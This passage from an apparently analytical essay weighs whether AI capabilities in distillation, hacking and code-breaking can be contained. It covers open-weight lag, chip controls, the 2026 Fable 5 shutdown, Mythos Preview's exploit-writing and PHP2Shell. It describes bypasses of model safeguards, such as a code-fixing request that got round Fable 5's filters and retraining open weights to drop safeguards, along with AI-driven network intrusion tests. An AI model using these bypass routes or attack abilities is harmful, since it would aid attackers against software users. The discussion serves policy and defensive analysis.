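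Distillation cannot copy a whole model. According to Toner, it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but the developer still needs its own model, chips and staff. Distillation is also unusually hard to block, even when a company keeps its model's weights secret, because the rival trains on answers from the same service that paying customers use.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

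People who want to misuse a model need none of these routes if its developer publishes the weights. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, so a closed model's abilities stay contained at most until an open-weight model matches them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. On its index, which combines many tests, the average gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

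The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. The longer estimate is probably the better guide to what open-weight models could do on unfamiliar problems.

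For attacks on software, open-weight models' lag behind closed ones in hacking ability matters more than their average lag. AISI put it at four to seven months, down from an earlier six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability. That April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in this ability that AISI had seen. If the lag stays at six or seven months, open-weight models should reach the same level in October or November 2026.

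A single impressive release can make open models' lag behind closed ones look shorter than it is. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which it planned to release with open weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general comparison of text answers, and cost 40% less. But the British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

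The lag is long enough for a software maker to find and patch many flaws, but much too short for hospitals to replace old equipment. The blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the lag at about six months and expresses little concern about it. It expects governments to react strongly once criminals do serious damage with open-weight models, and argues that campaigning for a ban before then would waste political support. That may be right about the politics, but a ban after the first disaster could only stop the release of stronger models, not delete the copies people already had.

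### Computing power as the new plutonium

Controlling fissile material has done more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and the nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. Training a leading model requires huge numbers of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs most of the factories that can make them, and Toner points out that stolen chip designs are of little use without such a factory. Chips are also physical objects with serial numbers, so a government can restrict their sale and inspect where they go.

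The effect of a leak is limited because people who download a model can use it but cannot train its successor without a great deal of computing power. Astral Codex Ten recalls that some early critics of OpenAI's plan to publish its work had expected powerful AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone compete with the best laboratories.

The need for plutonium is nevertheless a much stronger barrier than the need for chips. Every bomb needs its own plutonium, but one training run produces model weights that people can copy without limit. Each running copy needs chips, so money still limits how many an attacker can run, but these chips are much cheaper and more common than the ones used for training. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips trailed the best models by a year or less.

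Training a model of any given ability also gets cheaper, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. If the cost is C today and falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches a budget B after

ln(C / B) / ln(g)

years. A model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about four years if costs fell threefold a year, and after two years if they fell tenfold. The leading companies may spend more every year and stay ahead, but that doesn't help if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. Groups with ever smaller budgets will reach that level. Nothing comparable has happened to plutonium production, which still needs a reactor and a chemical plant.

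Chip restrictions therefore work best for lengthening the delay. They affect who can train a dangerous model first, but do much less to stop anyone from running one after its weights are public.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict access to finished models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

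On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) identifies this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The company later tested whether other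 models could repeat the results, which came from Amazon researchers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the one exploit in those results, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order kept nothing from attackers, who could have got the same help from a Chinese model outside the Commerce Department's control. Meanwhile, the organisations using Mythos 5 to protect their software lost it for two weeks. The government's case is stronger if the method could have been extended to the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic found no sign of that, though it accepts that somebody will probably find a general way round its safeguards eventually.

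The law was also uncertain. The export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This rule fits model weights well, but customers of a hosted model send questions to Anthropic's computers and receive only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. It finds the argument weak because the rules on releases to foreigners exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An earlier rule had put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Unlike Bernstein's case, which concerned his right to publish, this dispute was about whether anything had left the country.

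On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

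R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical bottleneck. An online service has no inventory to inspect, users can disguise their location, and an American can pass answers to a foreigner. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could exclude only foreigners. But the order shut down the service within hours, because the weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. A government can therefore enforce a complete shutdown of a hosted model, at least for a while. It could not have shut down an open-weight model this way, because other people would have had copies on their own machines.

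Such an order may also speed up the spread of AI beyond American control. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, expects other countries to want their own models if Washington can cut off their access without warning. The encryption rules likewise gave foreign customers a reason to buy from foreign suppliers.

### The September advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and not just a supplement, as CyberScoop reported in *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

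The advisory also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies said that figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. They judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

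Toner had been more cautious in April, when she told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies kept up. The agencies may have better evidence, but millions of requests do not show how much weaker the Chinese models would have been without them. The agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared on 16 July, so its answers can hardly account for most of K3's ability.

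The advisory alleges that the companies spread their requests over many accounts, sent them through resellers that removed identifying details, and automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. Providers can make this slower and more expensive by sharing information about suspicious accounts, but stricter checks will also block some legitimate customers. The agencies also suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

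Better detection can protect the next closed model, but it cannot remove what a student model has already learned. Moonshot had planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, six weeks before the agencies' warning.

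## Does AI that finds and exploits software flaws meet the conditions?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it did not plan to release to the public because the model was so good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. Anthropic had several weeks of test results, whereas OpenAI was largely guessing about the danger when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic first gave the model to companies that could fix the flaws the model found.

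### What the model could do

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave copies of the model the source code of widely used programs, asked each copy to find a vulnerability, and let it work without help. The model found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outside security contractors reviewed 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws until the software's makers had patched them, so for some it published cryptographic fingerprints that will let it prove later that it had already found them.

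One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines over the network. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. A search of FFmpeg, which many services use to handle video, cost roughly $10,000, the price Withers had imagined for a thorough search of one program. It found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. But Carlini and colleagues thought that flaw would be hard to exploit, so a flaw's age is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

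Mythos Preview stood out more for exploiting flaws than for finding them. In several hundred attempts against flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181. Krishnan writes that it turns known vulnerabilities into exploits 72.4% of the time. This figure probably comes from the Firefox test alone, since 181 successes in 250 attempts would give exactly that rate. The test used flaws that Mozilla had already patched, so the figure shouldn't be read as a success rate against software in general.

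In a broader test, Carlini and colleagues ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. It took full control of ten fully patched targets, and the older models took control of none. That is about one success in 700 runs, a low rate that an attacker can tolerate if each run costs little.

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work, which also make the model better at writing patches. This makes it hard to build a model that can patch flaws but not exploit them. Some of the company's engineers, with no formal training in security, asked the model for a serious exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, the range of people who could use an attack but not invent it, therefore includes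 people with much less skill than before.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave selected organisations access to the model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report within 90 days on what the partners had learned and fixed. In October 2026 it moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

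Glasswing is an example of Swire's information-sharing case, in which knowledge would help both attackers and defenders a lot, so its holder tries to share it only with defenders. Glasswing goes beyond coordinated disclosure because a software maker receives the tool that finds the flaws as well as a report of each one.

When Anthropic announced the project, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities. The search was only weeks old, and Anthropic was paying people to check the most serious reports by hand to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. Carlini and colleagues attribute the low figure to the length of that process, which means that many makers had probably not yet heard about their flaws. The figure suggests that finding flaws had become much faster than checking, reporting and fixing them. Krishnan treats it as proof that the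 existing system of disclosure has failed, but it is weak evidence of how quickly makers repair the flaws they know about.

### "Nuclear moment" or false alarm

Krishnan, an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve, published his comparison with the atomic bomb nine days after the announcement. He calls Mythos Anthropic's "nuclear moment" because its makers may not be able to control it. He says he is not comparing destructive power. Nuclear weapons let a state coerce others it would once have had to defeat in battle. He thinks a model like Mythos would give nearly anyone a kind of coercive power that only the strongest governments used to have.

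Krishnan's argument depends on timing. He reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match the model within six to 18 months, and considers the longer figure optimistic. He argues that better defensive AI would not help much in that time, because the slow parts of defence are purchasing, certification and official approval. A water company or a regional hospital may also lack the staff to act on a list of flaws. He wants Anthropic to reserve some of its free use for such operators, and regulators to have powers like those of the US aviation authority, which can ground a whole fleet at once.

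Nathan Lambert replied to warnings of this kind in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalls that people also predicted great danger from open versions of GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that those fears passed. He says an open version of Mythos would strengthen the best attackers but "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager". Anyone using it would need the weights, the software tools around the model, and enough computing power to run it. Lambert guesses that running a model of this size would take roughly 100 advanced Nvidia chips, at about $10,000 a day, though he warns readers not to treat his estimate as fact.

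Lambert also sees a drawback in keeping such models closed, because the world must then rely on one private company's judgement about the security of essential systems. But he finds the hacking risk more tangible than earlier fears, and accepts that it might make releasing some future model's weights hard to justify.

Lambert and Krishnan are mostly worried about different people. Lambert is right that $10,000 a day excludes teenagers, but a ransomware gang that expects a large payment could still spend that much, and one gang can attack many victims. Krishnan is right that such groups would gain a lot. If Lambert's estimate is even roughly correct, Krishnan's claim that nearly anyone would gain coercive power is harder to defend, at least until the price falls.

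### How large was the jump?

Later evidence supports part of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models almost equal using results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests too easy to separate the models.

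The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Glasswing appears to have contributed to this rise, but the project also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The count also doesn't show how many of the flaws have been patched on users' machines.

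The partners were mostly enthusiastic. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, said that the newest models had done a year's worth of its usual break-in testing in under three weeks. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. But in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools he already used.

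The curl result could be good news for defenders if earlier tools had already found nearly all of curl's flaws, because a much stronger model would then find few new ones for an attacker to exploit. That would be the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where more effort on both sides helps the defender. But few programs have had as much attention as curl, and Epoch AI still concluded that wide access to such models would force software makers to patch much faster.

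By then Anthropic had released Fable 5 with safeguards, so the strongest models were no longer confined to selected defenders. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. In practice tries are not independent, and a company can restrict the account of someone it sees trying repeatedly, but it loses that option when it publishes the weights.

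### The Zero Energy tests

In December 2026 AISI reported on its hardest test to date, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find, and its defences were stronger.

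Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical problem cut short another. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve out of 12 is a strong result, but the sample is small, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

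According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the models only a goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of the usual Windows defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, so each run began as if the attacker already had a foothold but no passwords. The network was small, with no real users and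 none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported. Both points seem right, but how much they matter depends on the victim. A large bank has staff watching its network at night, while the NHS trusts inspected before WannaCry all failed their inspections.

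At Lambert's guess of $10,000 a day, 15.4 hours of computing would cost about $6,400, or 38 times what AISI paid. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI spreads the cost of its machines over many customers, Lambert was guessing about a different model, and his 100 chips could probably run several attacks at once. An attacker with his own copy of the model would therefore pay between hundreds and thousands of dollars for each attempt. That is more than a teenager's pocket money would cover, but much less than a skilled team's wages for the weeks such an operation used to take.

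Results on real products are more moderate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Zero Energy is evidence about the second ability. The models' failures on Elite challenges suggest that the first was still limited.

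### PHP2Shell

Two months earlier, in October 2026, AI had made an old flaw in PHP usable. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and "PHP2Shell" names two vulnerabilities in it that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password.

The underlying weakness was decades old. PHP's developers had known about part of the problem since 2024, but thought it too complicated for anyone to exploit. In early August 2026, researchers at Calif, a Californian security company, built working exploits using OpenAI's models and their own expertise. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that OpenAI and Wiz, a Google-owned security company, later found the flaws independently. A Wiz researcher said the bug had gone unaddressed because no human attacker could use it.

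That description slightly overstates what the models did. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* noted that a human chose where to look, starting from a similar bug from 2004. Still, several groups found the same flaws within a few months of each other, after two decades in which nobody had shown that the flaws could be exploited. Rescorla had doubted that this would happen often. The case fits better with the clusters of rediscoveries that Herr, Schneier and Morris found.

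The researchers followed coordinated disclosure, and it held for more than two months. It then failed within two days of the planned release. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reconstructs the sequence from the PHP Foundation's own account and from Fastly's records of web traffic (all times are UTC):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers circulate online, without technical details |
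| 19:30 | PHP brings the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake; copies survive its deletion |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first tool named after the flaw |
| 07:41 | The software company Chainguard publishes versions containing the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP's official release |

None of these leaks required malice. A self-employed consultant who had posted the news on a forum apologised and said a contact had denied there was an embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Patching 70% of websites requires many organisations to cooperate, and any of them can make this kind of mistake. One attacker may not have needed the leaks. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy computers on 17 October, four days before the patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell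 Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

After PHP released the patch, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in 45 minutes, and later millions. These counts exaggerate the danger, since senders had labelled about a third of the early traffic that Fastly examined as defensive checking. But organisations could not know how the attack would unfold, and many temporarily took services offline. The British government took down 32 services. The Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia also took services offline, and Australia's cyber security agency took down the website carrying its own advice about the flaws.

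The known damage was small, with only a handful of confirmed break-ins about three weeks after the patch. WordPress runs on PHP, but no WordPress site was among the victims at the end of October (Arghire 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). The most serious known campaign targeted firewalls, some of which also use PHP. The attacker, whom the security company Dream believes to be Chinese, found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, chose 240 of them and broke into 24 (Greig 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). The attacker then concentrated on a network linked to the US government and took passwords and private keys.

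Dream found that this attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but it did not establish how much of the exploit AI had written. The attacker also needed a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control of the firewalls. That flaw had been public since May, but Palo Alto Networks released its fix only on 25 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks*. Palo Alto Networks said the campaign's method affected about 0.02% of its customers' devices.

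Slow patching makes the low damage more surprising. Two weeks after the release, about 29 million of the 46 million PHP servers in one survey were still vulnerable, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱*. The PHP project had issued emergency fixes even for some versions it no longer supported. Its foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

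Damage seems to have been low mainly because the exploit was fragile. It depended on the exact version of PHP, the memory settings and the way each application handled requests, so nobody could write one program that worked everywhere. Cloudflare had also put free filters in front of its customers' sites about nine hours before the official disclosure. Some experts later called the threat overblown. That fairly describes what happened, but the people who switched off their servers on 21 October had no way of knowing how much work an attacker would need.

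### The four conditions

**Defensive value.** A description of a single flaw has high defensive value if somebody maintains the software. A working exploit is less useful to defenders, but it can prove that a flaw needs fixing. PHP's developers left a known weakness in place for two years while they believed that nobody could exploit it. Only the software's maker needs this proof, not the public. The model has the highest defensive value of the three, whereas a bomb design has very little, because the model can search every program its holder cares about, check which flaws are real and help to repair them.

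**Reach.** A flaw in PHP or Windows affects a large part of the world's computers, but somebody still has to turn it into an attack. PHP2Shell showed that an exploit can work on far fewer machines than are vulnerable if each target needs its own adjustments. The model could remove much of that protection because it adjusts exploits well and cheaply. Open weights would let more people use it this way.

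An attack does more total harm when it reaches more targets, but the harm to each target has so far been mostly recoverable. This could change if attackers turned to physical systems. An attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and EU members attribute to Russian intelligence, could have cut off power to 500,000 people in winter if it had succeeded, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. That would have been far worse than WannaCry but far less harmful than a nuclear explosion. AI had not enabled any new class of attack among those the NCSC had examined by November 2026, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*.

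**Asymmetry.** For a single flaw, the advantage depends on whether owners install the patch, and millions had not installed PHP's two weeks after its release. A public exploit widens the gap because attackers can start within hours. The model speeds up finding and exploiting flaws more than testing and installing patches, which helps attackers in the short run. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the end, as they did with fuzzers, older tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. The curl result gives that forecast some support. But the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to benefit most from defensive AI while those with old equipment fall further behind, so the number of easy victims could grow even if defenders gain on average.

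**Containability.** The PHP flaws stayed secret for about eleven weeks, from early August to 20 October, and by then three groups of well-meaning researchers had found them. The exploit was even harder to contain, since attackers apparently built their own. Nobody could have kept the flaws or the exploit secret for years, but eleven weeks was long enough to write a patch.

Keeping weights closed gives defenders somewhat more time. At the lag AISI measured in July, open-weight models would have reached Mythos Preview's level by about November 2026, but the institute cautioned that its result did not predict whether these models would repeat the spring's jump. AISI thinks open-weight models may reach abilities like those of the two Astra models in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

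A developer that keeps the weights can also watch for misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored groups had used Claude to target about thirty organisations before the company stopped them. This monitoring is imperfect, but it makes a delay of some months more valuable. The delay protects people only if defenders use the model in the meantime, so "born secret" is a poor rule for this kind of AI. If it had applied to Mythos Preview, the 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD would have been left for someone else to find.

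## Do AI discoveries in code-breaking meet the conditions?

PHP's developers could remove the PHP2Shell flaws by changing PHP's code. A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption is harder to deal with, because the code contains no mistake to correct. AI models found several such weaknesses in 2026. Anthropic published some of them. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld others after consulting the US government.

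### Why nobody can patch mathematics

Modern encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. RSA relies on this difference, as an example with small numbers shows.

The owner of a key picks two primes, say 5 and 11. She publishes their product, 55, and a second number, 3. To send her the message 8, somebody raises it to the third power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55:

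8³ = 512 = 9 × 55 + 17.

The encrypted message is 17. To read it, the owner raises 17 to the power of her private number, 27, and again divides by 55. The remainder, 8, is the original message. She could find 27 because she knows the primes, 5 and 11. She used them to calculate (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, then chose 27 because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. Anyone who can factor 55 can find 27 the same way, so real RSA keys commonly use a product of more than 600 digits.

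A digital signature uses the same numbers in reverse. To sign the message 8, the owner raises it to the power 27 and gets a remainder of 2. Anyone can check that 2³ = 8, but producing the 2 should require the private number, 27. Computers rely on signatures to recognise genuine websites and software updates.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common system, relies on the difficulty of a different problem, roughly that of working out how many times somebody has added a point on a curve to itself. One such curve, P-256, protects much of the internet. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, though nobody has built one. *Post-quantum cryptography* therefore uses newer encryption and signature methods based on different mathematics. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding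 the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard in so many dimensions.

Public-key encryption assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, but nobody has proved that any of them is. The main evidence is that skilled people have tried to solve them for years and failed. That evidence is weaker once AI models can try approaches that people missed. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions shaky and suggests that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption.

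A patch can correct a program that departs from its design, but if the design itself is weak, every program that follows it is weak too. Sometimes a longer key makes up for the weakness. Otherwise the method must be replaced, and both ends of every connection must support the new one. Many devices also have a built-in key for checking updates to their basic software. The NSA warned in December 2026 that these keys may be difficult to change during a device's lifetime, so owners may have to replace the hardware. The problem resembles the one Blaze found in master-key locks, except that better methods are already available.

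### The attacks that Anthropic published

HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for post-quantum digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that in effect halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage.

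Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so if an attack on some method should take 2^128 steps, halving the strength leaves 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack in July, according to the site PostQuantum. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no systems for attackers to break into or defenders to replace. Publishing the attack helped the people choosing a standard and did not harm users.

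On 30 November Anthropic published a set of papers on lattices. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic described the main result as a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, so it overtakes them once keys are large enough, but it is much slower for keys of realistic size.

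An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old attack takes 2^n steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^(100 + n/2). The new attack is faster only when n is above 200. When n is 128, it takes 2^164 steps, about 69 billion times as many as the old one.

Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that Anthropic had shared the findings privately with several cryptographers in November. A new body of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found no practical break of the deployed standards. Knodel argues more broadly that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break a system built on it.

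Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* summarises Fortune's interviews with members of the group. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM thought that researchers might improve the attack but that it remained very far from practical. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that lattice designs with less internal structure now looked more secure. Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the long-term strength of the mathematics behind the two standards, which the US government wants everyone to adopt.

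### Does deployment explain what the companies withheld?

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

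The different treatment seems to depend on both whether a system is in use and how practical the attack is. Nobody used HAWK, whereas the withheld weaknesses affect systems in use. But organisations are already adopting ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Anthropic still published its attack on the mathematics behind them. That lattice attack is useless at real key sizes, and the withheld ones may be closer to working.

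All three cases fit a rule of withholding an attack if people use the method it targets and the attack either works or could plausibly be made to work. Three cases are too few to confirm that the companies follow such a rule, and outsiders cannot check how practical the withheld attacks are. The companies also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, which may explain part of the difference between the cases.

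Outsiders have one partial check. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

### October to December 2026

Governments and companies have made official statements about the withheld findings only since the start of December. Accounts of the earlier months come from unnamed sources. Reuters relied on two, according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) does not name its sources either.

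| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Private talks between the government and leading AI companies begin | VandeHei, unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic puts its code-breaking research on hold | Reuters, one unnamed source |
| November | Google's research comes almost to a standstill | Reuters, unnamed sources |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers | Anthropic |
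| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused its research | Press report |
| 2 December | The NSA warns operators of sensitive systems; three government bodies issue a milder statement | Official |
| 3 December | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expresses confidence in its post-quantum standards | Official |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA requested the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unnamed sources |
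| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic announce the withheld weaknesses | Joint company statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the pause at Google and possible new rules | Two unnamed sources |

The two government statements of 2 December differ in tone. In its own release, the NSA called the AI discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, a "significant threat", and told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In the joint statement with the US cybersecurity agency and the White House's cyber office, it said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

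Both can be true, because an attack could be years from working, or so expensive that only a government could afford to use it on a few targets. In either case the danger would not be immediate and widespread, but it would worry people who must keep military secrets for decades. The NSA was addressing those people, while the joint statement was also for a public that had been reading rumours of a total collapse of encryption.

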